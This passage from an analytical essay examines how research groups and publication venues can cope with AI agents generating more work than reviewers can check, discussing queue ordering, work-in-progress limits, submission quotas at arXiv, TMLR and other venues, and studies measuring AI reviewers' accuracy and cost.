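On a separate question about how they managed their attention, 57% of reviewers said they concentrated on certain parts of each change, the most common answer. That approach tied with spending more time on review for first place in helpfulness, but the margins of error for all eight options overlap, so the ranking means little.

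Newman and colleagues warn that reported helpfulness does not demonstrate effectiveness. In their data, 68% of those who had used AI in reviewing said it made them faster and 11% said it made them slower. Yet people who used it found it slightly harder to keep up with the volume, possibly because heavy loads had led them to use AI.

The survey has other limitations. Respondents compared their current work with their memory of work before AI, and they all came from a single company where AI is plentiful. Only about 9% of those invited answered, and frustrated reviewers may have been more likely to respond. Because respondents answered as reviewers, they may have rated measures that move work to authors more favorably than authors would. The top strategies are still plausible, but a group should measure whether they raise its accepted output.

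### Which result to review first

When reviewers will never reach everything, the order of the queue determines which results get reviewed at all. To get the most from limited hours, they should start with the highest expected value per review hour:

chance of acceptance × value if accepted ÷ hours of review

Suppose one reviewer has 10 hours and five results are waiting, with values in arbitrary units.

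| Result | Chance of acceptance | Value if accepted | Hours of review | Expected value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | 50% | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Experiment A | 60% | 10 | 2 | 3.0 |
| Experiment B | 50% | 10 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Paper | 30% | 30 | 5 | 1.8 |
| Long proof | 60% | 20 | 8 | 1.5 |

A reviewer who works down the table finishes the first four results in 9.5 hours, for a total expected value of 22. The proof has the highest expected value of any single result, at 12, but a reviewer who started with it would then have time only for Experiment A, for a total of 18.

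*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim et al., 2026) notes that such an order is only a rule of thumb when reviews vary in length and can't be split. With 8 hours instead of 10, the reviewer would finish the first three results, for a value of 13, and then lack time for the paper. Skipping Experiment B and reading the paper would give 17. The problem matters less if the reviewer can finish a review the following week.

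The right order also depends on what happens to results that nobody reviews. In the example group they go unused, so reviewers should start with the most promising. If people will use them anyway, as with answers a chatbot has already given, reviewers should look for likely errors first. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), on correcting two datasets used to test logical reasoning, puts the entries most likely to be wrong first, and accuracy rises fastest as people review those.

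The likelihood of an error is not enough to decide which answers to review. Park and colleagues built a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed reviewers to check 144. Ranking the answers by risk alone found about 142 wrong ones, but only 43 of those could be corrected with the available evidence. A ranking that also considered how easy and important each error was to fix found 144 wrong answers, 102 of them correctable. The researchers created the errors themselves and assigned the ease scores by type of error, so the gain in practice could be much smaller.

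The same test shows how this kind of ordering backfires. In one run, reviewers never reached any of the 60 answers that overstated how widely a finding applied, because such errors are hard to fix. Serious errors in general were more likely to go unread. In a research group, the ninety-page proof could likewise wait forever. Reserving two of the example group's 20 weekly reviews for the oldest results would prevent that and would reduce accepted results by at most 0.8 a week.

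Groups can estimate value per hour only roughly. In the study of code changes mentioned above, information available at submission explained only 20% of the variation in the number of review comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Taking a quick look at each result and sorting it into one of two or three classes is probably precise enough. Whoever does the sorting should not rely on the author's own estimate of importance, because authors will raise their estimates once those affect the queue.

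### Submission size

Smaller submissions help partly because reviewers spread their attention more thinly over large ones. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, analysed 330,343 code changes that each touched more than one file. Each additional file reduced the odds that a reviewer would comment on any given file by about 8.7%, so ten more files reduced them by about 60%. Files at the top of the list, which is usually alphabetical, were also slightly less likely to need a later bug fix than those further down. Submitters can therefore help, without taking more of the reviewer's time, by putting the riskiest part first.

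Very small submissions also use reviewer time inefficiently. *DeputyDev* (2025) notes that every review has a fixed overhead, mainly from switching context, which takes up the largest share of review time on small changes. Suppose the example group's two-hour review consists of 15 minutes of overhead, 45 minutes of reading that grows in proportion to size, and an hour of working out how the parts interact, which grows with the square of size.

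| Number of equal pieces | Hours per piece | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 2.88 |

Splitting each result into two pieces minimizes review time in this example, but the effect on acceptance may be more important. Suppose each half is sound 63% of the time, independently of the other. If reviewers can accept a result only when both halves are sound, they accept 40% of results. If they can accept the halves separately, they accept 63% of the work. Together with the shorter reviews, that would raise accepted output from 8 to the equivalent of 14.5 full results a week. This works only if half a result is useful on its own, which is often true of code but seldom true of a proof.

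Rahman, Codabux and Roy also found that medium-sized changes, of around ten files, had the lowest rate of later bug fixes. Very small changes may have done worse because they give reviewers too little context, but the data can't show that size caused the difference. Whether the changes in a submission are related probably matters as much as the number of files, since *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites findings that reviewers miss more defects when a submission mixes unrelated changes.

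Bloomberg tried small submissions with an agent that makes routine improvements to code. According to *Pomona* (2026), the first team to use it received 39 changes in three months and merged or rejected all of them. When a task was likely to become too large to review easily, the agent added the remainder to the team's list of future work. A team member started each change by hand, which limited the number of changes, so part of the success may be due to low volume rather than small size.

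Splitting a submission backfires when the pieces depend on one another. An agent that must keep each submission short can easily produce ten that make sense only together, and the reviewer then has to reassemble them. One team in the Microsoft study had so many interdependent changes open at once that nobody could tell what merging any one of them would do.

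## Matching generation to review capacity

Better evidence and a good filter narrow but do not close the gap between what the example group's agents generate and what its reviewers can judge. The remaining option is to have the agents start less work. *Stop Reviewing Lint (AI Agents & Theory of Constraints)*, a blog post about coding agents, describes a developer whose five agents produce 50 code changes a day. The developer reviews five of them, and the other 45 go stale and collect merge conflicts. Under Goldratt's third step, subordination, no stage should produce faster than the constraint can consume.

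### Rules for starting new work

Goldratt's own rule is *drum-buffer-rope*, which he and Robert Fox set out in *The Race* (1986). The constraint is the drum, since everyone works at its pace. The buffer is a small stock of work waiting in front of the constraint, and the rope is the signal that releases new work as that stock is used. In the example group, an agent would start a new result only when a reviewer finishes one. The group would keep about 12 results ready for review, three days' work, and somebody would investigate if the number fell below four.

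*Constant WIP*, or CONWIP, is simpler. Mark Spearman, David Woodruff and Wallace Hopp proposed it in 1990. The group picks a number, say 20, and an agent may start a new result only if fewer than 20 are unfinished anywhere on the line. This works almost the same as drum-buffer-rope here, because review is the last step. The two rules would differ if accepted results waited for an engineer to deploy them and the group counted those as unfinished too. Constant WIP would then slow the agents when deployment fell behind, whereas drum-buffer-rope limits only the work in front of the constraint.

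*Kanban* began at Toyota, and software teams later adopted it. It limits the number of results at each stage separately. The example group might allow six results in generation, ten waiting and four in review. An agent that finishes while ten are waiting keeps its result and starts nothing new. People can see at once where work is piling up, but they have more limits to set, and the agents stop more often.

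Whichever rule the group uses, a result that needs revision should still count toward the limit. Otherwise authors could make room for new work by leaving old work half finished. The group also needs an exception for emergencies, or it will resemble the emergency room that Reinertsen mocked for turning patients away once it reached a preset number. The group could let an urgent result exceed the limit and then skip the next start of non-urgent work.

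### Setting the limit

The example group reviews 20 results a week. If it wants a result to take one week on average from start to decision, Little's law gives a limit of 20 × 1 = 20 unfinished results. If agents need a working day for each result, about four of the 20 will be with agents at any time, four will be in review, and 12 will be waiting.

Lowering the limit speeds up decisions, up to a point. The table shows the effect when generation and review times are both exponentially distributed and any reviewer can take any result.

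| Limit on unfinished results | Reviewed per week | Accepted per week | Working days from start to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 17.8 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| 12 | 19.9 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| 20 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 20.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

With a limit of four, reviewers have nothing to read half the time, even though the agents could generate three times what the group can review. Raising the limit from 20 to 40 doubles the wait without increasing throughput.

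A limit of 12 looks best in the table, but the calculation leaves out interruptions. With that limit, only about four results are waiting, so if the agents lose their computers for two days, reviewers run out of work after one. With a limit of 20, they have enough for three days. Reviewers have no spare hours to catch up, so the group permanently loses four reviews, or 1.6 accepted results, for each day with nothing to review. Keeping four more results waiting only delays every result by a day. A group that is unsure of the right limit should therefore start with one that is too high and lower it until reviewers occasionally come close to running out of work.

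The buffer can also hold too much work for one reviewer and none for another. If each of the four reviewers covers a different field, and new results come from random fields, a shared limit of 20 allows only about 16.9 reviews a week. Giving each reviewer a separate limit of five brings the figure back to 19.9.

The group has to recalculate the limit when review capacity changes. If evidence packages cut a review to 1.5 hours, the same one-week target gives a limit of about 27.

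A group that already has a backlog needs to do more than impose a limit. After ten weeks of overload, the example group has 400 results waiting, and its agents would have to stop for about 19 weeks before the count fell to 20. The group would probably do better to keep the 20 most promising results and discard the rest, since agents can regenerate a discarded result if anyone asks for it.

### What a limit changes

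The example group accepts 8 results a week with or without the limit, but the limit shortens the wait. After ten weeks of unlimited generation, a new result waits 20 weeks for review, while under the limit it takes one week from start to decision.

Faster decisions also reduce the number of results a mistake can affect. Suppose the agents misread an instruction and every result they generate from then on is wrong. With the limit, at most 20 results can contain the mistake before a reviewer sees one. In the group with the 20-week queue, if reviewers take results in order of arrival, the agents would generate another 1,200 wrong results before a reviewer saw the first.

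Limiting generation raises throughput only if the overload was wasting reviewers' time. The most likely cause of waste is stale results that need a second review. If staleness had lengthened the example group's reviews to 2.5 hours, the group would be reviewing 16 results a week and accepting 6.4. A limit that kept results fresh would bring the number accepted back to 8. Reviewers who keep ten half-read results open also lose time whenever they return to one. If a group's reviewers finish each result in one sitting and its results don't go stale, it should expect shorter waits but no increase in throughput.

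Begeman recommends a hard cap on open code changes, partly because it needs no forecasting. His example is a team that can review ten changes a day and receives 9.5, so it has 19 open on average and each takes two days. If the team refused new changes whenever ten were open, it would turn away about 7% of them, and the rest would take half a day. Part of this improvement is only a change in what is counted, because the half-day figure leaves out the time developers may spend holding refused changes before trying again. Waiting before the work starts is still better than waiting after it, because an idea on a list doesn't conflict with anyone's code and the team can drop it without having wasted anything.

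### The objection that idle agents are waste

The limit leaves the example group's agents idle two-thirds of the time. A manager who has paid for the computers will find this hard to accept, and a company that measures agent-hours will record a steep fall in activity. Goldratt argues in *The Goal* that an hour gained anywhere other than the constraint is an illusion, because the whole line produces no more. Begeman makes the same point about people. Hospitals don't size emergency rooms to keep every bed full, and organisations that reward visible output lead people to fill idle time with changes that are barely worth reviewing.

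The objection is partly right, because reviewers who can spot the best results at a glance benefit from having 60 to choose from. The group can keep most of this advantage by limiting what agents submit for review and letting the agents decide how to use the remaining time.

One use is replication. Suppose agents generate 30 results a week instead of 60 and spend the other half of their time independently reproducing each one. Of these 30, 12 are good enough to accept. If replication exposes ten of the bad ones and none of the good, reviewers receive 20 results and accept 12, compared with 8 before. But replication takes up places under a limit that counts results from the start of the work. If it followed generation and doubled the time each result spent with agents, 12 of the 20 places would be with agents and only four would be left for the buffer. Running both at the same time, which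 is possible if the replicating agent gets only the question and the method, would leave ten for the buffer.

Agents could also make three attempts at each question and submit the best. If each attempt has an independent 40% chance of being good, at least one of the three is good 78% of the time. Accepted output would rise from 8 to 15.7 a week if the agent always recognised a good attempt, but would stay at 8 if it picked at random. Attempts at the same question are rarely independent, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Picking the most convincing attempt may select for errors that reviewers can't see, so the group should count escaped errors before relying on this method.

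The least risky use is probably to prepare work for review by running every routine test, fixing what fails and assembling the evidence. The post about coding agents gives an example with ten changes, of which seven have trivial faults such as bad formatting, two have real bugs and one is clean. If all ten go straight to the developer, they need up to 19 reviews, because nine come back after correction. If automatic checks send the trivial ones back first, the post's total is five, but that assumes the seven never reach the developer. If they return once they are fixed, the total is 12, still well below 19.

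### Open submission: arXiv's cap

A research group can tell its agents to stop, but a repository or journal that accepts work from anyone can only limit what it admits. Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each submitter to two papers a month and three active submissions at a time. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce papers, and moderators restrained only the few people who went well above it. She calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers.

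Submissions still rose by 4% in October, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. Nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without the cap, so the rise doesn't prove that it failed. But the cap alone cannot hold down the total, because it limits the number of papers per submitter and not the number of submitters.

The time an ordinary paper waits for moderation may also be a better test of the cap than total submissions. Gault quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. Good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. If the cap restrains those authors, moderators could save time even while submissions rise.

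Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to its volunteers' hours, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. This objection is stronger against a preprint server than against a journal, because a preprint server exists to distribute papers and mostly leaves readers to judge them. It would be stronger still if arXiv could do without moderators. As long as people check the papers, lifting the cap would let authors submit more, but the extra papers would wait in the moderators' queue.

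### Quotas at journals and conferences

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) launched in 2022 with a policy closer to a WIP limit. The journal calculated that its 150 editors and 1,500 reviewers could handle 150 submissions a month under strict individual quotas, and it planned to pause submissions temporarily if it received more. A pause fully protects reviewers from overload, but it favours whoever submits first, which gives an advantage to people who can submit quickly by using agents.

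By June 2026, TMLR was receiving 500 submissions every 19 days instead of every 60, or about 790 a month (Jessica, 2026, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*). The journal switched to an annual quota for each author on 1 July. Its editors had noticed many people sending four to six papers within a week or two (Lawford, 2026, *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*). Lawford also collects the rules at several other venues.

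| Venue | Limit | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers a month | The submitter |
| TMLR | An annual quota, adjusted for co-authorship | Every author |
| *The Accounting Review* | 8 first-round submissions in any 24 months | Every author |
| *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* (JPART), from 2027 | 3 papers a year | Every author |
| ICLR 2027 | 20 papers | Every author |

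At JPART, desk-rejected papers count toward an author's limit of two submissions a year. The American Accounting Association's *Editorial Policy* instead refunds half the submission fee after a desk rejection, which makes it cheaper to submit a weak paper. JPART's rule gives authors a stronger reason to hold back such papers, although careless desk rejections could keep an author from submitting again that year.

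### Whether quotas make authors screen their own work

Lawford's argument for quotas goes beyond reducing volume. An author with many drafts and few submission rights has to choose, and authors know a good deal about which of their papers are best. In his model, an author has M drafts whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and may submit K of them. If the author ranks them correctly, the average value of the submitted papers is

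1 − (K + 1) ÷ [2(M + 1)]

With two submissions allowed, the average quality of submitted papers is 0.70 for an author with four drafts and 0.86 for one with ten, compared with 0.50 without a quota. Making papers easier to write therefore improves the reviewed papers in this model, because each author chooses from more drafts.

Under a quota, authors only have to rank their own papers. They don't have to judge how good each one is, which they do poorly. Lawford cites a survey at a computer-science conference in which authors' median estimate of their papers' chance of acceptance was 70%, when about 25% were accepted. At another conference, ICML, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But citations measure attention as much as quality, and authors may rank less carefully once the ranking determines what they can submit. If the rankings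 were random, a quota would still cut volume, but the average value would stay at 0.50.

An alternative is a fee, which lets an author with five excellent papers pay to submit all five, while a quota of two would hold back three. Lawford shows that a fee gives better results if it deters all authors equally. It usually doesn't, because money matters more to some than to others. When each author has ten drafts and the quota is two, the quota does better if sensitivity to the fee varies by more than about 15% around its average, as long as nobody is priced out.

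In an extreme case, a fee can stop some authors from submitting at all. Suppose each author has eight drafts, and a given fee is twice as burdensome for half the authors as for the other half. A fee that held submissions to an average of two per author would lead the less burdened half to submit four each and the others none. The papers under review would have an average value of 0.75, compared with 0.83 under a quota of two per author.

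Lawford acknowledges that neither a quota nor a fee limits the number of authors, and the model takes the drafts as given. Some journals use both quotas and fees. *California Management Review* introduced fees in September 2026 because its submission caps had not been enough.

### Naito's priced and capped intake

Naito, who showed that compound growth in load eventually overtakes linear growth in capacity, proposes a more elaborate scheme called Flow-by-Flow. It limits the load on reviewers without anyone having to judge a submission's content first. The scheme gives each submission a score that estimates how much work it will cause, caps total reviewing time, and sends submissions that exceed the ordinary bounds through a slower route.

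The score uses only features that a computer can count, such as words, references and figures. Each count is divided by the median for the field in some fixed past period, which gives x₁, x₂ and so on. The score is

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

where the weights w come from records of how long reviews took. If all the weights are 1, a paper with twice the median length, four times the median references and half the median figures scores 2 × 4 × 1 = 8. The missing figures earn it nothing, so an author can't offset an enormous text by leaving out the charts.

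A submission with a high score, or from someone who has used up their allowance, must meet a further condition before it joins the queue. Naito argues that the condition should take up a verified person's time, because a fee large enough to matter to a rich company would exclude most other people. It must also apply to every submission separately, so that each copy takes more time. His example is a supervised wait of two hours times the score, which would be 16 hours for the paper above if ordinary submissions score 1. Naito doesn't recommend introducing this wait. He uses it to prove that a scheme can meet his requirements, and he hopes for a less burdensome one.

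The wait deters only low-value submissions. If a person's time costs 30 an hour, a two-hour wait stops anyone who expects to gain less than 60. A submission worth 10,000, with a score twice the ordinary one and so twice the basic wait, would go ahead unless the basic wait exceeded 166 hours.

What the scheme guarantees is that reviewers never work more than the cap, because it applies to the hours they actually spend and unfinished reviews carry over to the next period. It doesn't guarantee a decision within any particular time. The backlog, measured in reviewing hours, follows

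next week's backlog = max(0, this week's backlog + hours admitted − cap)

If the example group set its cap at 40 hours but admitted all 60 weekly results, it would admit 120 hours of work, and the backlog would grow by 80 hours, or 40 results, a week, just as it would without the scheme. To stop the growth, the group would have to raise the price, set quotas or hold a lottery so that only 40 hours of work got in. The admitted share would still shrink as demand grew, but Naito argues that openly deciding whom to admit is better than letting the quality of review decline silently.

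His simulations suggest that submission limits and the score together delay overload in the median system from year five to year eight. By the tenth year of the median run, however, half of the demand exceeds capacity. The parameters are assumptions, and the advantage disappears in most runs if authors learn to defeat the score within about six years. The submission limit is more robust. If administering it uses no review capacity, it never does worse than adding reviewers alone, and in fields where submissions grow by 50–100% a year, it delays overload for longer than adding reviewers alone in about 80% of runs.

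### How submitters get around limits

The easiest way around arXiv's cap is for coauthors to divide the submissions among themselves. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do this, since the limit applies only to the person who submits. Counting a paper against every author closes that gap, but a paper with ten authors then uses up part of ten people's allowances, although it may need no more reviewers than a paper with one. Lawford warns that this could discourage collaboration. Shah tries to solve this counting problem in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, and TMLR's quota is a version of Shah's.

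People can get around any limit by opening extra accounts unless their identities are checked, and Naito treats limits and identity checks as inseparable. ArXiv has moved in this direction. Gault reports that since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an existing author, whereas an academic e-mail address used to be enough. It is harder to stop people from borrowing other researchers' names. ICLR allows each author only one submission on which nobody qualifies as a reviewer, and it admits that this gives qualified researchers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they had no part in.

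Authors can also put more into each submission. Someone with six drafts and two submission rights could merge them into two papers three times as long, leaving reviewers with fewer papers but about as many pages. Some merging would be welcome at arXiv, which has complained about authors splitting one study into several thin papers. Beyond that, limiting only the number of papers shifts the reviewing work into longer ones. Naito cites patent applicants, who filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection when the European Patent Office began charging more for extra claims in 2008. His score counts several features at once to make such workarounds harder, but he expects language models to get steadily better at rewriting a text to fit any set of counts.

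A limit can also send papers elsewhere or delay them. ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which organises reviewing for conferences on language processing, let authors withdraw papers from its May 2026 cycle without the usual penalty and resubmit them in the next one, according to *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle*. This relieves an exceptional peak, but it only postpones the work if the next cycle is just as full.

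### Fairness to newcomers

A general cap barely affects most newcomers, who rarely have three papers ready in a month. They may even benefit if moderators spend less time on people who submit many papers. Rules aimed at new authors restrict them more. ICLR's one-paper limit applies to papers whose authors have never published at a major conference in the field, while established researchers may put their names on 20.

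ICLR has some evidence for the distinction. A quarter of the 2026 submissions with no qualified reviewer among their authors were rejected without full review, and those that got a full review were accepted at about half the usual rate. Many of these submissions were still excellent, and the organisers concede that the rule will also affect experienced researchers from neighbouring fields and junior researchers who have several good papers left over from earlier rounds of poor reviewing.

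The rule may not save much reviewing in return. Submissions without a qualified reviewer made up a fifth of the 2026 total, and about 40% of them came from authors with more than one such paper. Even with perfect compliance, the limit would therefore have removed less than 8% of all submissions, although ICLR expects much higher numbers for 2027. The cap of 20 would have affected under 0.2% of authors. The organisers say a much lower cap would have been defensible. They chose the higher one partly to protect students, who often can't control how many papers their supervisor signs and could lose a submission because of it.

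## Adding review capacity with people and AI reviewers

Goldratt's fourth step is to add capacity at the constraint. The example group would need to do 60 reviews a week instead of 20 to keep up with its agents. It can train more people to review or have AI do part of the reviewing. For proofs, it can also use software that checks every logical step.

### When a new reviewer pays back

A new reviewer reduces review capacity at first, because somebody has to train them. Suppose training takes eight weeks. A current reviewer spends five hours a week on it, and the trainee's own decisions do not count yet. The group loses 40 reviewer hours, or 20 reviews. Afterwards the new reviewer adds five reviews a week and makes up the loss in four weeks, so the group breaks even after 12 weeks. In general,

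weeks to break even = weeks of training × (1 + trainer's hours per week ÷ new reviewer's hours per week)

By the end of the first year, the group would be 200 reviews ahead, equivalent to 80 accepted results. If the new reviewer left after ten weeks, the group would be ten reviews behind.

The group needs eight more reviewers to reach 60 reviews a week, but training all eight at once would take all of its current reviewers' time. Training two at a time would take 32 weeks, and the agents' output may well have grown by then.

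Large conferences can recruit reviewers faster. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, report that submissions to the AI conference AAAI rose from about 15,000 for 2025 to more than 30,000 for 2026, while its reviewing committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. They warn that such a wide pool may include less experienced reviewers. Conferences also tend to ask the same people repeatedly. For its 2022 conference, ICLR merged the reviewer databases of three earlier conferences to reach more than 11,000 people, and it set up a mentorship programme because newcomers had no clear way to join.

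Some people who can review hesitate to do so. According to *Contributions Review Spring Cleaning Hackathon*, an announcement from the open-source software project Open edX, the volunteers should in theory have had enough capacity to review incoming code changes, yet the backlog persisted. One member suggested that it is not easy to feel legitimate as a reviewer. In *Our Experience at the Mathlib Reviewer Bootcamp 2026*, Hannah and Rida describe a four-day course for people who review contributions to Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Before the course, Hannah doubted she had the skills to give helpful feedback. If confidence is the main obstacle, a few days of training may make up for the time it takes much sooner than the 12 weeks in the example.

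New reviewers help less if every result still waits for the same senior people. At Mathlib, reviewers pass the changes they approve to a second queue, where maintainers do a final review (Lean community, *Mathlib reviewers*). Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 49 reviewers and 28 maintainers in January 2025. Reviewers had approved about a third of merged changes before a maintainer did. Buzzard (2025), in *review/triage meetings*, counted 1,171 open changes that month, and the number was slowly rising.

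Suppose the example group had junior reviewers check each result before its four senior reviewers did. If the final check took half an hour, the senior reviewers could decide on 80 results a week. If they didn't trust the first review and still spent an hour and a half on each result, they could decide on only 27.

### Comments, ranking and clearing

Groups use AI review to add comments for a human reviewer, rank the queue, or clear results without a human reading them.

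AI comments increase review capacity only if they save reviewers more time than they take to read. If they saved a net 15 minutes per review, the example group could do about 23 reviews a week, but if they added a net 15 minutes, it could do 18. In the Microsoft survey, reviewers who used AI did not find the volume easier to handle.

Ranking changes which 20 results people read each week. Ranking and filtering out weak results can each make those 20 more valuable, but a person still reads everything the group accepts.

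When an AI reviewer clears a result, it removes that result from the human queue entirely, even if the group goes on to use it. Whoever decides that the AI may clear a certain kind of result becomes accountable for results that no person has read.

### When clearing results saves time

Suppose an AI reviewer decides on half of the example group's results and accepts 40% of them, as people do. A naive count is that the 40 reviewer hours now cover twice as many results, or 40 a week. But suppose 5% of the cleared results hide an error, and each error takes the reviewers 10 hours to repair. The average human time per result is then

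0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 5% × 10 = 1.25 hours

and the group can handle 40 ÷ 1.25 = 32 results a week. People read 16 of them, which takes 32 hours, and spend the other eight hours repairing errors from the 16 they didn't read.

Clearing saves reviewer time only if

share of cleared results with an error × hours per repair < hours per review

When a repair takes 10 hours, the break-even error share is 20%. With an error share of 5%, the break-even repair time is 40 hours.

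| Cleared results that hide an error | Hours per repair | Results handled per week |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 38 |
| 5% | 10 | 32 |
| 20% | 10 | 20 |
| 5% | 40 | 20 |
| 5% | 100 | 11 |

The AI can save time even if it is less accurate than people. In the earlier example of skimming, two-hour human reviews missed a serious error in 3% of results. Repairing those errors would add an average of 0.3 hours to each human review, which raises the AI's break-even error share from 20% to 23%.

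The AI saves less human time if it clears only the easy results. Suppose each result it clears would have taken people one hour, and each result in the other half takes them three. The average human time is then 1.75 hours per result, and the group handles 23 a week instead of 32.

Repair hours also don't include the work other people lose when they build on a faulty result, or the harm if a company releases a model because of a faulty safety test. An error that nobody finds takes no time to repair, so a group that counts only repair hours will overrate an AI reviewer whose mistakes are hard to spot. The 5% figure may also sound too reassuring, because it is a share of all cleared results. The AI accepts only 40% of them, so one in eight accepted results would be wrong. Users who know this may start checking results themselves, and their hours won't appear in the group's log.

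Before the AI reviewer clears any results, the group could run it alongside the human reviewers for ten weeks and compare 200 decisions, which takes almost no extra reviewer time. Once the AI is clearing results, people should still read a random sample. At 16 cleared results a week, reading one in ten would take about three hours a week.

### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial of AI review, at AAAI-26, used AI to write comments on papers, but not to give scores or recommendations. All 22,977 papers that reached full review got one clearly labelled AI review in addition to at least two human ones, and the organisers did not replace any human reviewers. The AI system examined each paper in five stages, could run code and search the web, and criticised its own draft before finishing. It produced all the reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar per paper.

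Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, each about one review. On a five-point scale, respondents rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain errors themselves. About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not, but only 14% of committee members said an AI review had changed their view of the paper. Participation was voluntary, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

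The pilot did not measure whether human reviewers saved time. If two reviewers per paper had each spent ten minutes reading the AI review, the reading would have taken about 7,700 hours in total. Some respondents complained that the AI reviews were too long.

A separate experiment gives a rough idea of how well such a system might screen papers. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to plant 783 errors in papers from the previous year's conference, and another model judged whether the AI reviews caught them. The system caught 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a model given a single prompt. It caught 76% of errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance.

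In the example group, where 30% of results contain a serious error, a reviewer that missed 36% of errors would let one through in about 11% of cleared results. The group would still gain if a repair took 10 hours but lose if it took more than about 18. These estimates are rough because real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, newer models may catch more, and the experiment didn't measure how often the system criticises sound work.

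### The Nature-family study

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some made by the journals' own reviewers and the rest by three AI models. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of the 2,960 criticisms was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence.

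| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. The best humans still made more good criticisms in total, because the AI reviewers were limited to five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged about nine.

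The AI reviewers were strongest at laborious checks. One scientist was impressed that GPT-5.2 had read a paper's code, which the scientist seldom did because it takes so long. A common mistake was reporting something as missing when the paper contained it. One AI reviewer criticised a climate paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail. An author or editor has to spend time dismissing each false criticism.

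Kim and colleagues conclude that AI reviewers should complement human ones. Their study does not show whether AI could clear papers, because all 82 papers in it were eventually published and the AI had no rejected papers to recognise. The models tested are also about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### Anthropic's past incidents

Anthropic estimates that its automated Claude reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site, if the tool had read every code change. These bugs had got past the existing checks, so catching a third of them would be a real improvement. But Anthropic does not say how many incidents it examined or how often the tool raises false alarms. The analysis also leaves out bugs that people caught, so it doesn't show how many of those the tool would have missed if it had worked alone.

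The finding still suggests how much human time AI comments might save. In the skimming example, a two-hour review finds 90% of serious errors. If AI caught a third of the serious errors reviewers missed, reviewers could stop after 99 minutes, when they would have found 85%, and the AI's catches would bring the total back to 90%. The group could then do 24 reviews a week instead of 20. The gain would disappear if reviewers spent more than 21 minutes per result reading the AI's comments and dismissing false alarms.

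### Errors that AI authors and AI reviewers share

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice different things from the first. In the Nature-family study, when one criticism was taken from each of two AI reviewers, the two criticisms made the same point about the same part of the paper 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Adding a second AI reviewer may therefore help less than its own catch rate suggests. If two reviewers each miss 36% of errors, both will miss 13% of errors if their misses are independent, but 36% if they miss exactly the same ones.

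The problem may be worse when AI also does the research. If an agent checks its own work and corrects every error it can find, the remaining errors will mainly be ones that its model misses. A reviewer built on the same model could therefore have a catch rate far below the 64% in the AAAI-26 experiment. The Nature-family study suggests that models share blind spots, but it did not test an AI reviewer on an AI author's work.

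Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) caution in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an agent's criticism of its own work may not be an independent check. They cite a 2023 chemistry system whose makers found that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct outcomes from flawed ones when evaluating its own work. A reviewer from a different model family may have different blind spots, although the three models in the Nature-family study came from three companies and still overlapped. Rerunning the experiment is a more independent check because the outcome doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion.

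Reviewers often lack the random seeds or execution records they need to reproduce a run. Ding and colleagues examined 24 automated research systems and found that code had been released for 83% of them, but seeds or execution records for only 38%.

### Who verifies the AI verifier

An AI reviewer can often produce evidence that is much easier to check than the original result, such as a failing test, a counterexample or the line of code that contradicts the paper. A person may need two days to find a counterexample but only two minutes to confirm one. If people have to repeat each AI review to verify it, then AI review only moves the work, which is a common objection to using it.

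This kind of evidence exists only when the AI finds an error. If it finds none, a person has no equally simple way to tell whether it examined everything or missed a bad step. The objection is therefore much stronger against AI that approves results than against AI that comments on them.

*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models the difference between AI that checks claims and AI that imitates reviewers. Let T be a paper's true value and Δ the error that reviewers make when they judge by appearances. If a share q of the evaluation rests on proper checks, the paper's score is

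S = T + (1 − q)Δ

and, if Δ is independent of T, the correlation between score and true value is

1 ÷ √[1 + (1 − q)²r]

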